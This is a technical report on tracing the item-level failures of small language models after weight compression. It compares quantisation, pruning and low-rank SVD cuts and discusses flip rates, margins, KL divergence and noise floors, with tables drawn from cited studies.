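# Localising capability loss when small language models are compressed

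## Small language models, weight compression and item failures

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Its output depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Weight compression replaces those numbers with approximations that take up less memory. Developers usually check the compressed model by comparing its share of right answers on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, with the original model's share. The two shares can be almost the same even when the compressed model gets some questions wrong that the original answered correctly. Localising capability loss means tracing those failures to the layers or weights whose compression caused them.

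*Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) gives an example from Granite-4.0-H-1B, a model of about one billion weights. At 16 bits per weight, the model correctly defines "dirge" as a mournful song. After compression to roughly 2.6 bits per weight, its output describes "dirge" as an unrecognised word, perhaps a misspelling of "dire". Compression removed the definition but not the ability to use the word in fluent sentences, one of which has people taking "a dirge through Europe".

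### How a transformer chooses the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the design in a way that suits questions about location. Text enters as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model looks up a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, for each token. That vector is the start of the residual stream: a running total, one for each position in the text, to which every layer adds something. If $h_\ell$ is the total after layer $\ell$, then

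$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads. Each head compares the current position with itself and all earlier ones, turns the comparisons into proportions that sum to one, and adds up information from those positions in those proportions.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) then works on each position separately. In its standard form it has two weight matrices. The first, $W_{\text{in}}$, turns the $d$ numbers into a longer list; a simple nonlinear function $g$ then acts on each number in that list; and $W_{\text{out}}$ turns the list back into $d$ numbers for the stream:

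$$\text{MLP}(x) = g(xW_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}}$$

When the list is four times as long as $d$, as is common, these two matrices hold $8d^2$ weights, while the layer's attention matrices hold $4d^2$. The MLP therefore contains about two thirds of the layer's weights, which makes it an obvious target for compression.

Small models have roughly 16 to 36 such layers. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, the evaluator can compare the scores of the candidate answers. The question's margin is the right answer's score minus the highest score among the wrong answers.

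Because every layer only adds to the stream, Ferrando and colleagues can write the logits as a sum, with one term for the original token, one for each attention head and one for each MLP. (The sum also involves layer normalisation, a rescaling step that fits this picture only if its scale is treated as fixed.) Each term captures only a direct contribution, so a layer's full effect on an answer can't be read off the sum. What layer 10 adds to the stream, for example, is also input to layers 11, 12 and so on, and changes what they add. Damage to layer 10 therefore affects the answer both directly and through the later layers.

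### What counts as small, and why anyone compresses such models

There is no agreed size below which a language model counts as small. *Less Is More*, a 2026 account of putting small models into a mobile app, uses the term for models that typically have fewer than 3 billion parameters (in practice, weights). *What is the Role of Small Models in the LLM Era* (2024) treats size as relative to the larger model being compared. In this report, "small" means roughly 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, and models of 7 to 9 billion are the usual comparison.

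Memory is the main reason to compress small language models. Apple's June 2026 announcement of its third generation of foundation models notes that conventional models need all their weights in active memory. Apple's larger on-device model, with 20 billion parameters, avoids this by keeping most of its weights in flash storage; the standard one has 3 billion parameters. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) estimates how large a model can fit on an entry-level Android phone, which has 4 GB of memory, perhaps half of it free for a model. It multiplies the number of parameters by the bytes each one takes and adds 25%, so 2 GB can hold at most 3.2 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The same calculation gives 0.8 billion at 16 bits.

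Many people who run models on their own machines never choose how much to compress them. Singh and colleagues point out that Ollama, a popular tool for running models locally, downloads a 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B by default. They also counted over 200,000 builds in the same family of compressed files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Their results suggest that how much ability survives compression depends heavily on model size. At about 2.6 bits per weight, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters lost 66.6% of the rare-word definitions it had given correctly at baseline, while the 7-billion-parameter version lost 3.6%.

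### Quantisation, low-rank compression and pruning

Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it to one of a limited set of values (256 at 8 bits, 16 at 4 bits). Whole-model quantisation rounds the weights in every layer, so the damage is spread throughout the network.

Low-rank compression replaces a weight matrix with the product of two thinner matrices, usually by truncated singular value decomposition (SVD), which keeps the strongest components of the matrix and drops the rest. An input pattern that affected the matrix's output only through the dropped components no longer affects it.

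Pruning sets some weights to zero, or removes larger units such as channels or entire layers. The remaining weights keep their full precision, though some methods adjust them to compensate for the pruning.

The most direct evidence on how quantisation and pruning compare on small models comes from *Revisiting Pruning vs Quantization for Small Language Models* (Zhou, Kurz and Zhao, 2025). The paper tests two quantisation methods (AWQ and GPTQ) and two pruning methods (SparseGPT and Wanda) on five main models of 1 to 3.8 billion parameters, plus Qwen2.5-0.5B as a check at the smallest size. It matches the methods by nominal storage, comparing the removal of 50% of the weights with 8-bit quantisation, and the removal of 75% with 4-bit. This ignores the space needed to record which weights were removed, so if anything it favours pruning.

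Their figures for Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters illustrate the pattern. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the model's internal vectors before and after compression, averaged over layers. At 20 decibels the error has a hundredth of the original signal's power, and at 0 the two are equally strong. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. ARC-challenge and OpenBookQA are sets of multiple-choice science questions.

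| Treatment | Signal-to-noise (dB) | English perplexity | ARC-challenge (%) | OpenBookQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (16 bits) | – | 10.98 | 38.48 | 31.20 |
| AWQ, 8 bits | 53.34 | 10.98 | 39.25 | 30.80 |
| GPTQ, 8 bits | 49.05 | 10.98 | 38.48 | 31.00 |
| SparseGPT, 50% removed | 15.12 | 15.54 | 36.18 | 27.80 |
| Wanda, 50% removed | 9.81 | 16.38 | 34.38 | 24.40 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 22.91 | 11.79 | 36.60 | 29.40 |
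| GPTQ, 4 bits | 18.22 | 12.02 | 39.16 | 25.60 |
| SparseGPT, 75% removed | 1.82 | 155.99 | 19.28 | 12.00 |
| Wanda, 75% removed | 0.56 | 1436.60 | 19.71 | 11.60 |

Quantisation is clearly the gentler treatment. Across the five main models and seven tasks, Zhou and colleagues put the largest loss of accuracy at 1.81 points for 8 bits and 5.6 points for 4 bits. The corresponding losses for pruning are 16.61 and 48.07 points. (Their full results contain one slightly larger 8-bit loss, 2.02 points for Llama 3.2 1B on the yes/no benchmark BoolQ, which changes nothing of substance.)

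The 0.5-billion-parameter model's ARC-easy score drops from 65.53% to about 55% at 8 bits and about 52% at 4 bits, far outside the range of changes in the other five models. This might reflect a real weakness of very small models, but it seems at least as likely that the intact model was scored differently, because the 8-bit version's internal vectors are about as clean as those of the larger models and its scores on most other tasks barely change.

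Preserving a model's internal vectors more accurately doesn't guarantee better answers. At 4 bits, AWQ preserves the vectors of Qwen2.5 better than GPTQ does, but it scores higher only on OpenBookQA and lower on ARC-challenge. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek R1 went from 51.1% to 66.2% on BoolQ after SparseGPT removed half its weights. Zhou and colleagues suggest that pruning retains large weights that carry syntactic information, but they didn't test this. The original 51% is close to guessing on yes/no questions, so a change in how often the model answers "yes" could also raise the score a lot. Under either explanation, the average score is a poor guide to what the model lost.

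The study compares only averages and leaves out low-rank compression. Low-rank methods have practical uses, often alongside quantisation. In *Compressing Large Language Models using Low Rank and Low Precision Decomposition* (2024), for example, adding low-rank factors to a 2-bit version of Mistral-7B lowered its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 6.19 to 5.71 and used 0.38 extra bits per weight. Low-rank compression is also attractive for localisation because an experimenter can easily confine it to a few layers.

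### Same score, different failures

Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions and the intact model gets 400 right, or 80%. Two teams compress it, and both compressed models get 390 right, a loss of two points. The ten questions the first team's model loses all depend on a negation, such as which of four items a visitor may *not* bring into a museum. The second team's model fails 25 questions that the intact model got right, scattered over every subject, and gets 15 right that the intact model got wrong. The overall score doesn't distinguish the two models, but a museum should avoid the first.

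The same kind of cancellation occurs in real evaluations. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audits public results from 1,707 evaluations of compressed models. In 145 of these, the compressed model's accuracy exactly matches the original's, but in half of those 145, more than 7% of the questions changed between right and wrong. The useful unit is therefore the item, one test question (or one matched pair of questions) scored separately, and the event to study is the flip, in which an item goes from right to wrong after compression.

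Once failures have names, it is natural to ask where they come from. That question runs together three others.

Comparing the original and compressed weights layer by layer shows where they changed most, but the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. *Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) gives an example from fine-tuning, which is further training rather than compression. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B both learned to reverse a preference, and in both models about half of the weight change fell in the later half of the layers. Yet Deng's readings of the intermediate layers suggest that Qwen overrode its old preference late in the network, whereas Llama rewrote it in the middle.

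The location of an item's computation is a property of the intact model, and it may span several layers. For example, one layer may add a fact to the residual stream, a later attention head may carry it to the final position, and an MLP near the end may turn it into a high score for the right token. A large error at one layer also doesn't show that the trouble began there. In most of the models that Zhou and colleagues tested, the signal-to-noise ratio falls more or less steadily from the first layer on, even though every layer was compressed, probably because each layer works on the errors of earlier layers as well as adding its own.

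Comparing a model's answers before and after compression is enough to identify which items fail. But a list of failures doesn't by itself show where in the model the capability loss occurred, because an item that the intact model only just got right may fail under almost any damage, wherever it is.

The central design of this research is meant to connect small language models, weight compression and item failures. One copy of a model is damaged at one depth, a second is damaged in the same way at another depth, and a third is damaged lightly throughout. The items that each copy fails are then compared. Deng did this with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, using 278 matched pairs of short texts that differ in a single word or phrase, such as a negation. The three treatments were low-rank compression of late MLPs, low-rank compression of middle MLPs, and 8-bit quantisation of the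 whole model.

If the same items fail whether the low-rank damage is in the late or the middle layers, its depth probably doesn't matter much. If they also fail under quantisation, they may just be fragile. But if some items fail only under late low-rank damage, something about them plausibly depends on the late layers.

This reasoning holds only if the treatments are comparably strong, which using the same settings doesn't ensure. Deng cut matrices in Qwen2.5-7B to the same rank in either the late or the middle layers. Accuracy on a separate set of 240 items fell from 96.7% to 93.8% with the late-layer cut, but to 69.6% with the middle-layer cut. Quantisation to 8 bits, by contrast, may cause too few failures to reveal any pattern among them, if it harms a small model as little as Zhou and colleagues' averages suggest.

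## Measuring which items a compressed model loses

A compressed model can gain almost as many right answers as it loses, leaving its total score nearly unchanged. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) reports this for a 27-billion-parameter model that picks one option from a fixed list. On 31,275 public questions, a 4-bit copy got 436 wrong that the original had got right and 430 right that the original had got wrong, a net loss of six.

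### Losses, gains and the flip rate

Suppose that out of $N$ items, $L$ go from right to wrong after compression and $G$ go from wrong to right. Then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{G - L}{N}, \qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{G + L}{N}$$

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) introduced the flip rate for compressed large language models. This is the share of answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right after compression. Gains offset losses in a model's overall accuracy, but both add to the flip rate. The rate leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised it by another 20 to 40% on multiple-choice tests. The paper cites a forerunner, the "label loyalty" that Xu and colleagues measured on compressed BERT models in 2021.

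Tracing lost capability requires the losses alone, which can be calculated from the two published figures. The share of items lost, $L/N$, is half the flip rate minus half the signed change in accuracy. The table gives this share for Dutta and colleagues' results with Llama2-7b chat on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The uncompressed model scores 47.21%.

| Method | Change in accuracy (points) | Flips, both directions (%) | Right to wrong (%) |
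|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 8 bits | +0.08 | 0.60 | 0.3 |
| bitsandbytes, 8 bits | −0.30 | 4.15 | 2.2 |
| SmoothQuant, 8 bits | −2.36 | 13.62 | 8.0 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | −0.62 | 7.50 | 4.1 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | −0.58 | 8.26 | 4.4 |
| bitsandbytes, 4 bits | −1.51 | 10.65 | 6.1 |

Under 8-bit quantisation, the share of lost items ranges from 0.3% to 8.0%, so bit width alone evidently does not determine how much a model loses. Much of the spread is probably because GPTQ rounds only the weights, while the other two 8-bit methods also round the activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes as it runs.

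Gains keep up with losses even though, on a four-option question, a right answer can change to any of three wrong ones, while a wrong answer has only one right option to change to. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices, which is smaller when the model is wrong, so wrong answers change more easily. For Llama2-70b chat on MMLU, the gap averaged 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong.

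In their figures for 4-bit bitsandbytes quantisation, the intact model gets about 632 of every 1,000 questions right and 368 wrong. Compression turns about 32 of the right answers wrong. It also changes about 49 of the wrong answers, and half of these switch to the right option, compared with the one in three expected from random switching. The 24 gains offset most of the 32 losses, so accuracy falls by only 0.8 points.

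The flip rate also detects damage at particular depths that accuracy misses. When Dutta and colleagues removed progressively more of the last layers of Llama2-13b, MMLU accuracy barely changed at first, while flips rose almost in proportion to the number of layers removed.

### The margin account of a flip

Take an item that the intact model answers correctly with margin $g$. Compression moves every option's score a little. Let $d$ be the resulting change in the margin, negative when the right answer loses ground. The new margin is $g + d$, and the answer flips when

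$$g + d < 0$$

A large enough margin therefore protects an item whatever causes the damage. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) states that the answer can't change if every option's score moves by less than half the margin $g$. The right answer's score then falls by less than $g/2$ and each other option's score rises by less than $g/2$, so the right answer still scores highest.

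To turn this into a probability, suppose that the shifts follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The chance of a flip is then

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{g}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, an item with margin 0.3 flips when the shift is more than 0.6 standard deviations below zero, which happens about 27% of the time. An item with margin 2.0 needs a shift of four standard deviations, which happens about three times in 100,000.

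If the compression strength doubles, so that $\sigma = 1$, the first item flips 38% of the time and the second 2.3%. Stronger compression begins to affect items that weaker compression leaves intact, even if both spread their damage over the same layers. Two lists of failed items can therefore differ simply because one model was compressed more strongly.

*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tests how well the normal curve fits reward models, which score other models' answers. For six reward models in a 4-bit format, with 6,765 comparisons each, flip rates lay close to the curve once each model's margins were divided by its own $\sigma$. The fit was worse for general chat models acting as judges. With a simple 4-bit rounding of Qwen2.5-3B, the formula predicted that 23.6% of items would flip, but 37.6% did, because items flipped at margins of three to five standard deviations, where the curve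 predicts almost no flips. In this case, rounding spread across a small model was enough to flip firm answers, so such flips alone don't show that compression damaged a special mechanism.

Studies also disagree somewhat about the shifts in margins. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026), on quantised models that call software tools, treats them as noise with a mean of about zero. According to Blagojevich and Sunderland, Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama instead find that quantisation shrinks margins roughly in proportion to their size. Proportional shrinkage alone would never flip an answer, because a positive margin would stay positive, so there must also be a downward shift or some scatter.

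Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, fitted a line to margins before and after rounding in a 421-million-parameter encoder, which reads a question with its options and scores each option instead of writing text. They found hardly any shrinkage. The margins fell by an average of 0.43 at 4 bits, with a scatter of 1.30, and by an average of 1.23 at 3 bits, with a scatter of 2.47.

### Uncertain items and two copies of one model

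Items with smaller margins in the intact model should be more likely to flip, whatever the exact shape of the shifts. Khan and Tiwari tested this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen flipped item had a smaller margin in the intact model than a randomly chosen unflipped one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.99 for 8-bit rounding, 0.91 for 4-bit and 0.78 for 3-bit. It was 0.91 when they deleted the top eight of the encoder's 28 layers, and 0.72 when they removed a quarter of the attention heads.

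The margin predicts flips under treatments whose mechanisms have little in common. Any other proposed predictor must improve on the margin's predictions before it can help locate the capability loss within the network. This applies to Deng's wrong-dip, which measures how far the middle layers lean towards the answer that the intact model finally rejects.

The choice of questions matters as much. Rounding to 4 bits changed 4.3% of the encoder's answers on items like those in its training data, where its median margin was 5.7. The same rounding changed 21.4% of its answers on 800 questions from public benchmarks, where the median margin was 0.7.

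In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) tested whether disagreement between two copies of Qwen3-0.6B, one 8-bit and one with fewer bits, could be used to warn a user that the 8-bit copy's answer is wrong. They asked both copies the same 8,398 multiple-choice questions.

Copies with nearly the same score often gave different answers. A copy with 6-bit weights scored 49.8% and the 8-bit copy scored 49.5%, but their answers differed on 15.8% of the questions. For Qwen3-1.7B, the scores were 67.6% and 67.5%, and 9.8% of the answers differed.

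However, disagreement added almost nothing to the 8-bit copy's own probabilities as a way to detect wrong answers. Khan and T compared it with entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability evenly over the options. Entropy detected the 0.6B model's wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.682, and the best disagreement score reached 0.684. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.832.

That correlation overstates how far uncertainty determines the effect of compression. The disagreement score was one minus the probability that the 6-bit copy gave to the 8-bit copy's answer. If the 8-bit copy gives its answer a low probability, a near-identical copy will too, so the score is high even if compression changed nothing. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between the two copies' probabilities, had a rank correlation with entropy of only 0.405, so uncertain items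 still tended to change more under this mild compression. The relationship can reverse under severe compression. At 3 bits the correlation was −0.411, because the damaged copy was close to guessing and therefore differed most from the original where the original was confident.

Khan and T also added random noise to the weights of the 0.6B model, with the same average squared error as 4-bit rounding. The rounded copy changed 50.6% of the answers, and five noisy copies changed between 45% and 68%. The noisy copies were about as informative about errors as the rounded one, which suggests that rounding affects answers in such a model mostly through generic disturbance. The wide range among the noisy copies also shows that equal error in the weights does not ensure equal damage at the output.

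### KL divergence, total variation and the number of flips

An item can move a long way towards failure without flipping, so researchers also measure how far the probabilities themselves have moved. Let $p_i$ be the intact model's probability for option or token $i$, and $q_i$ the compressed model's. Two common measures are

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|, \qquad \text{KL} = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

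Total variation (TV) is the amount of probability that compression moves from some options to others. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio of the intact model's probabilities to the compressed model's, weighted by the intact model's probabilities. Both are zero when the probabilities have not changed.

Total variation and KL divergence can't be used to predict whether a particular item flips. Suppose compression changes one item's probabilities from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), and another's from (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) to (0.7, 0.25, 0.05). Total variation is 0.2 in both cases. Only the first item flips, though the second has the larger KL divergence (0.146 against 0.090).

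Averaged over many predictions, the relation is much tighter. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 models with their originals. The copies came from nine families of perturbation:

- three kinds of weight quantisation (simple rounding, GPTQ and AWQ)
- three kinds of pruning (SparseGPT, Wanda and removal of the smallest weights)
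- quantisation of the model's stored attention values
- removal of whole layers
- random noise in the weights

Felicio ran each copy and its original on the same text and counted the positions where the most probable next token changed. The ratio of the share of changed positions to the average total variation between the two models' next-token distributions had a median of 1.05, and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. For example, if 4% of the probability moves on average, the most probable next token changes at roughly 4% of positions.

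Doubling a small shift in all the scores doubles the change in the margin and the total variation, but it quadruples KL divergence. Flips therefore grow roughly with the square root of KL, and the constant of proportionality varied fourfold between combinations of model and text. A KL of 0.01 could mean that anywhere from 1.3% to about 5.7% of choices changed. Felicio traces most of this variation to averaging. In worked arithmetic solutions, for example, a few uncertain tokens account for most of the divergence, and taking the root after averaging gives them too much weight.

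For one model on one kind of text, though, all nine families lay within 5.5% of a single curve relating flips to KL. Layer removal deviated most, with 5.5% fewer flips than expected from the other families, and only its deviation remained statistically significant after correction for testing nine families. The size of this gap is uncertain because only 24 of the 802 copies had layers removed. On computer code, the shared KL curve did not fit well, and some families deviated by as much as 43%, but total variation still predicted flips well in the eight models tested.

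These results show how many decisions change, but not which items fail or which layers are responsible. A ratio near one is compatible with damage anywhere in the network. The number of flips also doesn't determine how much accuracy changes, or in which direction. In Gemma-3-4B, two pruning methods produced the same KL divergence and nearly the same flip rate on arithmetic problems, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

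Total variation does measure how strongly compression changes the output probabilities. If late and middle low-rank compression move the same amount of probability but break different items, the difference is harder to attribute to strength. This comparison needs care because low-rank compression was not among the nine families, and damage confined to certain depths can behave differently. In Khan and Tiwari's encoder, rounding produced 0.92 flips per unit of total variation on familiar items, close to Felicio's figure, while deleting top layers produced only 0.07. The deletions flattened the probabilities severely but left most options in the same order. Matching the treatments on total variation would therefore have greatly overstated the effect of layer deletion on answers.

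### The noise floor

Some of a model's answers change even without compression. Computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can alter the last digits of a score, which can change which of two nearly tied options scores higher. The order can change when questions are processed in larger batches, when the program is restarted, or when a different program or low-level routine (kernel) is used for the same calculation.

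Exact ties add to the problem. Many models compute scores in bfloat16, a coarse 16-bit format that left neighbouring scores in Felicio's data 0.0625 to 0.25 apart. The top two tokens had identical scores at a median of 1.16% of positions. These ties accounted for most of the flips under the weakest perturbations, and Felicio recomputed the final scores at 32 bits before analysing margins.

Blagojevich and Sunderland measured the other sources by running two decision models on the same 2,400 questions in the serving programs llama.cpp and vLLM and in the transformers library. The table gives the number of changed answers, including changes from one wrong answer to another.

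| What changed between the two runs | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart, llama.cpp, 16 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Restart, vLLM, 16 bits | 0 | 4 |
| Restart, vLLM, 8 bits | 5 | 0 |
| Restart, vLLM, 4 bits | 20 | 22 |
| Batch size, 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Kernel | 10 | 14 |
| Program, transformers to llama.cpp | 6 | 16 |
| Quantisation to 8 bits, llama.cpp | 21 | 25 |
| Quantisation to 8 bits, vLLM | 51 | 39 |
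| Quantisation to 4 bits, llama.cpp | 139 | 84 |
| Quantisation to 4 bits, vLLM | 139 | 136 |

Quantisation to 4 bits clearly changes more answers than anything else. Whether the effect of 8-bit quantisation stands out depends on the comparison. It changed 21 of the 9B model's answers under llama.cpp, where restarting the program changed none, but restarting the 4-bit version in vLLM changed 20 answers without any change to the weights.

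An experimenter should therefore measure the floor under the same conditions as the compression test and report how far the compressed model's losses exceed it. If the intact model ran in one program and the compressed copy in another, the floor measurement has to include the same change of program.

If a treatment flips 21 items and the floor is 8, compression probably caused about 13 of the flips, but subtracting the floor doesn't show which ones. To study individual items, it is better to run the intact model and each compressed copy several times and set aside any item whose answer varies between runs of the same model. The floor can be as low as zero. When Khan and Tiwari's encoder ran with 32-bit arithmetic on one machine, changing the batch size and question order altered none of 2,294 answers.

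Whether a difference counts as noise also depends on the research question. Khan and T are interested in copies with fewer than 8 bits, so they call the 5.0% of answers that differ between their 8-bit copy and the 16-bit original of Qwen3-0.6B a noise floor. Deng's design includes 8-bit quantisation as a treatment, so there the same 5.0% would be the effect under study.

This matters more when the test set is small. The highest floor Blagojevich and Sunderland recorded was 0.92%, and at that rate two or three of Deng's 278 matched pairs would change without any compression. Even if no pairs changed in a control run, the underlying rate could still be as high as 1.3% at 95% confidence, which is between three and four pairs.

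## Low-rank compression at one depth and quantisation of the whole model

The bit width of a quantised model and the rank of a low-rank cut are both poor guides to how much capability a model has lost. For example, a cut to rank 64 keeps four times as large a share of the MLP matrices in Qwen2.5's 0.5-billion-parameter model as in its 7-billion-parameter model.

### Truncating a weight matrix

A weight matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns turns a list of $n$ numbers into a list of $m$ numbers. Singular value decomposition rewrites it as a sum of simple components:

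$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{\min(m,n)} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

Each component detects one input pattern, $v_k$, and adds one output pattern, $u_k$, to the result, with a strength set by the singular value $\sigma_k$. The components are ordered from strongest to weakest, and truncation keeps only the first $r$. A program can store these as an $m \times r$ matrix and an $r \times n$ matrix, with the singular values multiplied into either one. This takes $r(m+n)$ numbers instead of $mn$, so it saves space only if $r$ is below $mn/(m+n)$.

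The discarded singular values determine how far the matrix has moved. If $\|W\|$ is the square root of the sum of all the squared weights, and $W_r$ is the truncated matrix, then

$$\frac{\|W - W_r\|}{\|W\|} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{k>r}\sigma_k^2}{\sum_{k}\sigma_k^2}}$$

A matrix with singular values 10, 5, 2 and 1 has an energy, the sum of their squares, of 130. Keeping only the first two components discards 5 of the 130, so the relative error is √(5/130), or about 20%. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, no matrix of rank two comes closer to the original.

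### The same rank in different models

The published configurations of Qwen2.5 give the shapes of its MLP matrices, and the effect of a cut to rank 64 follows by arithmetic.

| Qwen2.5 model | MLP matrix | Share of full rank kept | Numbers stored, as a share of the original | Largest possible relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 896 × 4,864 | 7.1% | 8.5% | 96% |
| 3B | 2,048 × 11,008 | 3.1% | 3.7% | 98% |
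| 7B | 3,584 × 18,944 | 1.8% | 2.1% | 99% |

The last column applies to a matrix whose singular values are all equal. Trained matrices concentrate more of their energy in the components with the largest singular values, so the real error is smaller. An experimenter has to compute it for each matrix.

Deng cut to rank 64 at all three model sizes. Keeping the same share of full rank as at 0.5B would require rank 146 at 3B and rank 256 at 7B. If late cuts broke more items at one size than at another, the difference could come from the model's size or from the strength of the cut.

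Qwen2.5 uses a gated MLP, which has three weight matrices instead of the standard two, and cutting all three should also do more damage than cutting one. $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ each widen the vector. The model applies a nonlinear function to the gate's output and multiplies the result by the other output, number by number, and $W_{\text{down}}$ then narrows the product. Deng reports the rank but not which of the three matrices were cut, nor exactly which layers counted as late and middle. Two other treatments of late layers in the same paper cover 12.5% and 15% of the layers, so the low-rank cut may have covered a similar share.

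### Weighting the error by typical inputs

Plain SVD treats all input patterns as equally common. Suppose a layer triples its first input and passes the second on unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1. Truncation to rank one keeps only the first component. But if the first input is usually around 0.1 and the second around 10, the first component contributes about 0.3 to the output and the second about 10, so truncation removes nearly all of the layer's output.

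Activation-aware SVD avoids this by minimising the error in the layer's output, $\|WX - W_rX\|$, where $X$ holds inputs recorded while the model reads some sample text. The procedure has four steps:

- compute $A$, the average of $xx^\top$ over the recorded inputs $x$
- multiply $W$ by $A^{1/2}$, which enlarges the directions that real inputs use most
- truncate the SVD of the product
- multiply by $A^{-1/2}$ to undo the scaling

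In the example, this procedure keeps the second component.

*Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search* (Thoma, Groezinger and colleagues, 2026) compared several such methods under the same storage budget. The paper's own variant, KFAC-SVD, also weights each output by how strongly the model's prediction error depends on it. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B when each method keeps 90% of the weights in the model's linear layers. Accuracy is the average over six benchmarks.

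| Method | WikiText-2 perplexity | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 63.33 |
| ASVD | 65.09 | 47.89 |
| SVD-LLM | 10.14 | 52.27 |
| KFAC-SVD | 8.49 | 55.84 |
| KFAC-SVD, ranks chosen per matrix | 6.51 | 61.83 |

All four compressed models are the same size, but one loses 1.5 points and another loses more than 15. Storage saved is therefore no better than rank as a measure of dose.

The choice of sample text also affects the damage from compression. Thoma and colleagues recorded their inputs on WikiText-2. SVD-LLM raised perplexity on that collection from 6.14 to 10.14, but on C4, a collection of general web text, from 9.47 to 39.63. Dropping a component that is rarely used on the sample text adds little error there, so performance on items unlike the sample may fall far more than the average suggests. Deng mentions no sample text for the low-rank cuts, which were probably plain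 truncations.

### Choosing a rank for each layer

The last row of the table gives different matrices different ranks. To choose them, Thoma and colleagues estimate how much the whole model would suffer if matrix $i$ kept only a share $c$ of its numbers:

$$L_i(c) = S_i(c)\cdot \alpha_i \cdot \bigl(1+\beta(d_i)\bigr)$$

$S_i(c)$ is the share of the matrix's energy that the cut would discard, after the weighting described above. The factor $\alpha_i$ converts this share into damage at the model's output. It is found by compressing only that matrix to a tenth of its parameter count, measuring the KL divergence of the model's predictions from the original ones, and dividing by the energy lost. The last factor depends on the depth $d_i$ and is larger for early layers, because their errors pass through more of the network. A solver then picks the set of ranks with the lowest total estimated damage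 that fits the storage limit.

They added these ingredients one at a time while keeping 60% of the weights. The figures are perplexities on WikiText-2.

| Basis for choosing the ranks | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Same share kept everywhere | 33.97 | 18.00 |
| Discarded energy alone | 65.70 | 32.57 |
| Plus each matrix's measured effect on the output | 27.56 | 15.58 |
| Plus the extra cost for early layers | 16.08 | 15.07 |

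Using discarded energy alone was much worse than treating all matrices the same. Evidently, losing 10% of the energy in one matrix doesn't do the same damage as losing 10% in another. In the comparison of late and middle cuts, the matrices at both depths of a given model have the same shape, so the same rank saves the same space. But even matching the relative weight error would not have matched the damage.

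A better method, suggested by the calibration step, would be to cut the late and middle MLPs separately at several ranks, measure how much each cut changes the output, and compare late and middle cuts that change it by the same amount.

The extra penalty for early layers lowered Llama's perplexity by 42% and Qwen3's by 3%. Thoma and colleagues fit the strength of this penalty to each model, so the gap probably reflects a difference in how errors pass through the two models. A depth correction developed on one model family shouldn't be applied to another without checking that it works there.

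### Low-rank cuts that improve answers

Cutting a layer's rank doesn't always harm the model. In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) introduced LASER, which replaces one weight matrix in one layer with a low-rank version. They tested it on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, using CounterFact, a set of questions about facts such as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux. They varied the type of matrix, the layer and the share of the rank kept.

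Drastically reducing the rank of GPT-J's attention matrices changed little. Reducing the rank of its MLP matrices did harm in the early layers but helped from around layer 20 of 27. The best single-layer cut raised the share of right answers from 13.3% to 24.1% without further training. Perplexity on GPT-J's training data rose only slightly, from 4.8 to 5.0 for cuts to the MLP's input matrix and to 4.9 for cuts to its output matrix. Sharma and colleagues found the 24.1% result by searching over many layers and ranks, so a typical late cut should be expected to help less.

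When a mild cut corrected the model's answer to a question, the answer stayed correct after stronger cuts. Most of the corrected answers concerned facts that were rare in the training data. Before the cut, the model had usually answered these questions with a common word such as "the" or "of".

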